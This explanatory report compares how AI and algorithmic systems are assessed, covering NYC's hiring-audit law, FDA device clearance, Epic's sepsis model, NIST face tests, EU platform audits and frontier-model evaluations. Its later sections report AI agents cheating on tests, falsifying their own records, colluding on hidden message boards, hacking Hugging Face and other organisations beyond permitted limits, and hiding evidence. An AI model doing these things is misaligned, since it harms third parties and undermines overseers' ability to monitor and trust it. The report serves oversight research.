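The city agency that wrote the rule also enforces it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the agency enforced the rule between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them.

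The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The violations are only potential because the Comptroller does not decide whether an employer broke the law.

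Both reviews covered the same companies under the same rule, so most of the difference must come from the reviewers. The agency admitted to limited technical expertise but rarely used its arrangement to get help from the city's technology office, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also did not use its form for such reviews, the "Enforcement Workbook".

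The agency waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline by posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might not have produced many cases, since rejected applicants rarely know whether software was involved or why it rejected them.

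The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. This leaves the largest gap unaddressed, which is employers that should have published an audit and did not. The Comptroller's comparison does not cover them, because all 32 companies in it had published one. Only someone who can require an employer to disclose how it uses its software can tell these employers from exempt ones.

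The agency has since become much more capable. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that, under a new commissioner, the agency created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026 and has warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

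### How the FDA clears AI medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device must do more than publish statistics before selling it. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 such devices by mid-2025, most of them software that helps doctors interpret scans. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

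The FDA's reviewers first ask whether the new device has the same intended use as the old one. If the technology differs, they ask whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions and whether the data show that the device is at least as safe and effective. They read the manufacturer's description of the software, its analysis of what could go wrong and its test results, but they do not normally run the software themselves. The manufacturer of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans would typically run it on stored scans that specialists have already labelled, and report how many bleeds it caught and how many healthy scans it flagged.

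If the older program caught 90% of bleeds and the new one catches 91% with no more false alarms, the new one has a good case for clearance. The manufacturer usually does not have to show that doctors who use it make better decisions or that their patients have better outcomes. The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) application, but for most devices it does not.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or about 6%, in 182 recall events. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were already there when the FDA reviewed the devices.

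Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (a test on data from patients), and devices without it tended to have more recalls. Other differences between the devices could explain some of this association. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch quickly. Larger companies may also have more customers to notice faults.

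Recalls are an incomplete measure of safety. Many are software corrections rather than withdrawals, and some serious faults will never lead to a recall. If a program misses one stroke in 20 and the doctor misses the same ones, the hospital will probably record missed diagnoses, and nobody will report the software.

Doctors cannot easily fill the gap by reading the FDA's public summaries. Lin and colleagues (2025), also in JAMA Health Forum, reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices. Nearly half did not state the design of the study behind the application, and about 95% did not describe the patients' demographics. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital with many elderly patients cannot tell from such a summary whether the manufacturer tested the device on elderly people.

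### The sepsis model that no regulator had checked

Some medical software has reached hospitals without any such review. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was how reliably the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They found 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

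At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied partly on billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while the researchers used clinical criteria. Epic's figure may therefore have been accurate, but for a less useful definition of sepsis. A later study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) in NEJM AI found that the original model did little better than guessing when it was tested only on scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs in the data that doctors already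 suspected sepsis.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That September, the FDA said in guidance that software that warns of sepsis is a medical device, and in April 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test made by Prenosis. The US health department required suppliers of health-record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their predictive models, but in December 2025 it proposed dropping this requirement.

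The researchers could do their study because their own hospital used the model and kept records of its scores and the patients' outcomes. They did not need access to the model's inner workings, and they had none. An auditor at Epic's offices with full access to the code would have lacked patient outcomes from a hospital where Epic had not tested the model.

### What NIST learns from faces that vendors have never seen

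NIST tests face recognition software free of charge for vendors that choose to submit it. The vendor sends a compiled program, which NIST can run but not read. NIST runs it on its own computers against millions of government photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures. It uses the same photographs for every vendor and never shares them with vendors, so vendors cannot train on them.

NIST tests face recognition programs on two tasks. In verification, the program decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In identification, it searches a database for a match, as in a police search. In either task, the program can miss a true match or report a false one. It gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

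The best face recognition programs are now extremely accurate on good photographs. NEC, a Japanese vendor, announced in 2025 that its program had an error rate of 0.07% when NIST tested it on searches of a database of 12 million people. This figure is much more reliable than Epic's because the testing was independent and used secret data.

NIST's tests also provide the best evidence on differences in accuracy between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 programs on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. Many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. Most had their highest false match rates for West African, East African and East Asian faces and their lowest for Eastern European faces, though several programs from China did well on East Asian faces. Rates of missed matches varied much less. Error rates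 have fallen a great deal since, but NIST's regularly updated tables still show large relative differences in false matches, even for leading programs. A tenfold difference between tiny rates may matter little for unlocking phones, but it can matter when searching millions of faces.

### Why a police department gets different results

NIST tests a face recognition program at a fixed threshold with photographs of known quality, but a police department chooses its own threshold or uses none. If a department searches for 1,000 people who are not in its database, a threshold that allows false matches in 0.3% of searches would give it about three wrong leads. With no threshold, a program set to return the 20 most similar faces for every search would give it 20,000 wrong candidates.

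The photographs differ too. A still from a shop's security camera may be dark, blurred and taken from above. NIST includes some poorer images in its tests, and programs do worse on them, but it cannot know what a given department will upload. Vendors can also submit prototypes, so the program at the top of NIST's table may not be the version the department bought years ago.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a public measurement institute, tested the face recognition program that British police use to search the Police National Database and published its results in December 2025. At one of the settings it tested, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people (9.9% of Black women).

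Police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The Guardian reported that they reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The laboratory could measure the effect of each threshold but could not decide which one the police used. The Home Office has since bought a different program, which it says showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

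How officers use a match also matters. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face recognition search wrongly matched an old photograph of him to a security video. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after false matches, and that some departments had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition alone. An accuracy test of the software would not have shown that the department lacked this rule.

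A regulator can examine how a company uses face recognition. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition on shoppers without testing its accuracy or adequately training staff, who then followed or searched innocent people. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The company had used it in some stores for about eight years and had stopped before the settlement, after a Reuters investigation in 2020.

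### Platform audits and the Commission's case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts and choose advertisements. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met each of its duties and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion tells readers little without the conclusions on individual duties. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform must say what it will change or justify doing something else.

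The Act contains some protections against a lenient auditor. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, a firm that sold the platform related services in the previous year cannot audit it, and no firm can stay for more than ten years in a row. But many of the platform's duties are vague. For example, it must not design its interface in a way that deceives users, and it must reduce "systemic risks" by reasonable means. The platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. The auditor may challenge them but has few established alternatives.

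The Commission can investigate the same duties itself. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, read internal documents, interviewed experts and told the company its preliminary conclusions in July 2024. The first round of audit reports did not come out until late that year. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations:

- X sold its blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, and so misled users about which accounts were authentic.
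- Its public archive of advertisements was slow and left out important information, such as who had paid.
- It put unjustified obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

X has challenged the decision in court.

An auditor could have noticed all three, since outsiders could see the badge, search the archive and apply for data. The archive is the easiest to check because the Act lists what each entry must contain. The badge requires more judgement. An auditor who uses X's published conditions as the benchmark can confirm that paying users receive the badge as X describes, and still miss the Commission's question of whether users would misunderstand it. Even an auditor who agreed with the Commission could only recommend a change.

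The Commission also gathers evidence that a platform would have little reason to seek. In its case against the shopping site Temu, it made test purchases and provisionally concluded in July 2025 that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. It said that Temu's risk assessment had relied on general industry information instead of data about its own marketplace.

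However, the Commission is slow. It took two years to decide on three duties at one company, X, and left other parts of that investigation open. By contrast, annual auditors cover nearly every duty at every large platform. The Commission can at least use their reports to find the duties where a platform's own auditor could not give a positive conclusion.

### Better assessors and better standards

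Imagining a flawless assessor who applied the same standard helps separate the two sources of failure. In New York, such an assessor would have caught the problems that the city overlooked and the mathematically impossible ratios. It would still have given a ratio of 1.0 to the tool whose top 20 scorers were mostly men, because the rule requires counting everyone above the median. Replacing private auditors with city employees would not change that ratio either.

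NIST is already close to ideal as an assessor of face recognition because it is competent, takes no money from vendors and keeps its test data secret. But a police department needs a different test, one that uses its own photographs, threshold and officers. For medical devices, the equivalence standard lets manufacturers avoid the question of whether patients benefit. The FDA has some freedom to ask for clinical data but seldom uses it.

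For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing and related fields. Many wanted technical standards to make audits more consistent, but some had found that standards restrict what an auditor looks at. New York's rule has both effects. It is narrow enough to miss serious discrimination, but the Comptroller could catch the city's mistakes largely because the rule specifies what an audit must contain. Someone re-checking an auditor's view that X's badge was not deceptive would have had no such requirements to check against, and might only have been able to offer a second opinion.

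## Assessments of frontier AI models

Frontier models have no agreed test comparable to New York's impact ratio or NIST's false match rate. Assessors mostly choose their own questions and methods, so before relying on their findings, a reader has to know what they asked, what they had access to and how long they had.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose little risk of sabotage, which it defines as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviews these reports by asking for more evidence and judging whether the conclusion follows, but it does not repeat Anthropic's experiments.

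METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, an internal critique and sample test data, and let it question key employees. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, whereas the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the others by then, so the review also improved Anthropic's argument.

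METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR again saw the unredacted report and an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios and knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

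METR also objected to Anthropic's evidence about what the model cannot do. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first said this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on the five. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* again criticises Anthropic's reliance on staff surveys, and cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

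Anthropic monitored only about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If Anthropic picked the monitored sessions at random, a model that misbehaved in ten sessions would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of avoiding monitoring in all of them.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it is not available to a reviewer who has to reach a conclusion before a model's release. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but according to METR, Anthropic's publication check only made the wording of one minor point vaguer.

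### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

METR is best known for measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it. METR gives the model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

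The result of a METR test depends on how METR marks each attempt, and cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts unusually difficult to mark. In June 2026, METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model sometimes looked for the expected answer instead of working it out.

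| How METR counts a detected cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure, which is its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how such differences arise. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 57% if it discards them and 70% if it counts them as successes. The first rate suggests a time horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

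None of the three methods of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success can overstate that ability, because the trick may work only on that test. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

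METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. In November 2025, it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Within eight months, the same measurement largely failed for Sol.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be correct, but it is much less independent than a measurement by METR would have been. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not change the evaluation's conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

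### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation examined past events that had left records. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, why, and whether they tried to hide it.

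OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

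Around 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications, apparently all experiments, in about 7% of the records.

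The three investigators first spent two days on site at the end of July, working with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have made the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August. On the last visit, it provided a broader set of records, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

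The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 records themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at a million tokens each, one record would take a person about 50 hours to read, and all 1,300 would take more than 30 working years. So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked what they could.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and another, asked to review the same action, made excuses for it. The team did not catch any analysis agent lying but doubts that it would have noticed. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the team, afterwards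 described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

The main facts are still fairly secure, because they rest on many messages that the team could count and sample. The account of the agents' reasons is weaker, since it depends more on summaries by unreliable readers. The team could not explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved like this. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained the research model. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs were outside the investigation's scope.

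According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the full inquiry METR has in mind would go further. It would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that OpenAI should offer the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, or that the law should require such access after serious incidents. The comparison is apt because the board can examine a wreck without the airline's permission.

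### Cyber tests with the safeguards off

Government institutes have concentrated on what models can do, and UK AISI has published the most. In spring 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of task. In one, the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours.

According to a summary of the institute's post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

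OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The lower figure for Mythos Preview may reflect a different set of tasks or a different way of scoring. Even one complete attack shows that a model can carry it out, but neither result shows which model is better at it. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

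The scores also depend on how much computing power UK AISI lets a model use. The institute found that raising the usual limits changes both the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the most capable models seem to be improving.

In its cyber tests, UK AISI normally switches off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. This makes sense for measuring what the model itself can do. If the model fails without the filters, a customer who has to get past them is unlikely to do better with the same effort and tools. If it succeeds, the institute has learned little about what customers could do, because the filters might stop all of them, so someone has to test the filters separately. The result does apply directly to anyone who steals the weights and to anyone at the developer who uses the model without filters.

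On 28 September, the institute published its tests of what GPT-6 Astra would do without being told to. In simulations, Astra sometimes carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people build into their own, even though the targets were off limits. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the cyber classifiers off.

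OpenAI found the opposite in its own testing. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. Both sets of results can be right. Astra may break the rules less often than Sol in general but more often when a forbidden attack would help it finish its task, and probably few of OpenAI's tasks offered such an opportunity. A company that looked only at the average would miss this. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

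The 29% rate at which Astra attacked software projects does not apply to the public version, because the institute chose the situation and turned off filters that customers cannot turn off. But developers and testers routinely run models without these filters. GPT-5.6 Sol had its cyber classifiers off when it joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

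### How UK AISI's own test went wrong

UK AISI found the same danger in its own work. In late July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

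In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 runs with Sol (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models behave this way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that it had left behind. A repeat of the test could give very different percentages.

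The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, which made the task wrongly appear unsolvable within the intended limits. OpenAI points out that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks but had no explicit rules for using the internet. Neither point fully explains what happened, since some agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

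Outside assessors can evidently cause harm as well as detect it. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at Irregular, a private testing firm, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI, a government evaluator, has since tightened its internet access controls and begun introducing monitoring that can stop a running test. It also planned to have METR, a private evaluator, review the incident.

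### The US centre falls silent

The American counterpart, CAISI, has published much less. In late 2024, it and the British institute reported on joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its best-known later work concerns Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST published the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

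The weights of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are public, so the centre could test both without the developers' agreement. The centre may still not be fully independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Its measurements could still be right, and other researchers can check them because the weights are public.

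The centre then stopped publishing its regular assessments, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that a director hired in April lost the job within days and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. With a small budget and no permanent director, the centre may have been unable to keep up its work.

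Critics fear, because of the staff's reported contact with the White House, that officials could alter or suppress findings to favour the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But outsiders cannot check unpublished findings, and the centre may still be testing models in private.

### What the authorities have brought to light

Authorities with legal powers have produced allegations and questions so far, but hardly any findings about frontier models.

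The European Commission's AI Office is analysing the companies' answers to the Commission's general questions about outside testing and monitoring. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

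A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers (Reuters, 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). An investigation does not mean that any of them broke the law.

California has gone further by making specific accusations in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges 80 incidents of lost control and accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state has not yet proved these allegations. If the figure of 80 is confirmed, it would be the suit's most important contribution to public knowledge so far, because independent investigators have examined only a few such incidents in detail.

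The number also depends heavily on what counts as an incident, which the court may have to define before it can count them. UK AISI recorded 19 actions in ten runs of one test, which a lawyer could count as 19 incidents, ten or one. The 80 could likewise range from a major break-in to an agent briefly exceeding its permissions.

### Which kind of assessor can support which claim

| Claim | Outside evaluators | Government institutes | Authorities with legal powers |
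| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model has a dangerous capability | Some evidence, but METR's main measure has become unreliable for the strongest models | The best public evidence, at least for cyberattacks | No published findings |
| A model breaks rules to finish a task | Clear evidence from tests and from real incidents | Clear evidence from tests and from UK AISI's own incident | Allegations by California |
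| A developer's safety argument is sound | METR's detailed reviews | Little published | The Commission is analysing companies' answers |
| An incident had a particular cause | A partial answer for Hugging Face, within limits that OpenAI set | A fuller inquiry by UK AISI into its own incident | Lawsuits may force companies to hand over records |
| A company broke the law | They can only supply evidence | They can only supply evidence | They can bring cases or impose penalties, subject to the courts |

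The firmest result of the year, shown in the second row, is that models sometimes take forbidden routes to a goal. METR and UK AISI found this separately, using different methods. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June. In July UK AISI announced that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the figure for Sol at 12.6% of tests. The two organisations define cheating slightly differently, so their rates are not comparable.

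Nobody has produced comparable evidence that a frontier model lacks a dangerous capability. METR's reassuring conclusions about Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol rely partly on a developer's own evidence and on trends. They are sensible expert judgements, and METR published its reasoning so others can criticise it, but they would not satisfy someone who distrusts the developer.

An assessor's identity may affect how a model behaves during testing. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. Evaluators who work inside a company and use its accounts might therefore see slightly better behaviour than its customers do.

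### Who noticed the incidents first

Agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to report the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, twelve days after they had set up their main message board, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks before the agents set up that board. Its June report describes cheating, attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and a case in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared such cases, because this suggested the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

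Events over the following weeks weakened that inference. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI cooperated for days on a forbidden project, and the company traced the attack to them only after the victim had gone public. These events do not refute the inference, because METR was writing about catastrophic misalignment and most of the attacking agents ran on a different model. METR had also warned that a pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring. The periodic assessment had correctly identified the tendency that led to the attack, but it could not detect the attack.

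OpenAI staff may have had an earlier warning. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear whether anyone at the company recognised this as a problem at the time.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations. The evaluations dated back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers, one of them UK AISI, had found further cases.

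UK AISI's security staff discovered an incident in its own test on 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The agents had begun their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, so even the organisation running the test took about three days to notice. It then stopped every run within an hour. The delay occurred because UK AISI relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the agents as they worked.

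These discoveries came from continuous monitoring, searches of old records or victims who spoke up, and none came from a scheduled outside assessment of a finished model. An assessor who tests a model for two weeks in spring cannot see what agents do in July. Such assessments can still be useful, because a fault that an assessor finds and the developer repairs before release never becomes an incident.

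A legal duty to report incidents helps only in part. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents have done. Before 20 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have reported the attack as its own.

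## Ways of dividing the work between auditors and the state

No assessor of frontier models has yet combined deep access, independence, enough skilled staff and legal power. Most proposals for regulating AI therefore split the work between private auditors and public bodies. They differ mainly on who should test for the most dangerous capabilities and who should act on the results.

### Splitting the work by risk and secrecy

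Stein and colleagues choose an assessor for each task in three steps:

1. **Criticality.** How severe and uncertain are the risks, how sensitive is the information, and how much does it cost to verify the developer's claims? High answers favour a public body or an auditor that the state appoints.
2. **Efficiency.** Who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them? A large volume of work that involves no sensitive information favours private firms.
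3. **Suitable auditor.** Which type of assessor has the strengths that the first two steps call for?

Stein and colleagues would leave most governance and security audits, and black-box tests such as benchmarks, to private firms under public oversight. For example, a private auditor can check whether a company's safety committee met before each release, because the methods are well established and a leak would do little harm. Stein and colleagues want a public body directly involved in testing whether a model without its filters can help someone make a pathogen, because this takes grey-box or white-box access and rare expertise, and the results themselves could be dangerous.

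Stein and colleagues base their argument on a pattern in their nine case studies, in which public bodies do more of the auditing where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market. The pattern shows how governments divide the work, but the study did not measure how well those divisions work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the conditions.

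They also assume that AI belongs with aviation and nuclear power, but their scores don't establish this. They rated each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and took the average. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI's score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could be closer to accounting than to aviation, or more critical than anything else in the study. Someone who thinks AI disasters are very unlikely could follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private auditors.

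Keeping secrets does not always require the state to do the audit, because governments can give private auditors' staff security clearances. Stein and colleagues recommend clearances for the most sensitive audits. Technical methods can also help protect secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind researchers expect hiding prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators, whose questions may be secret.

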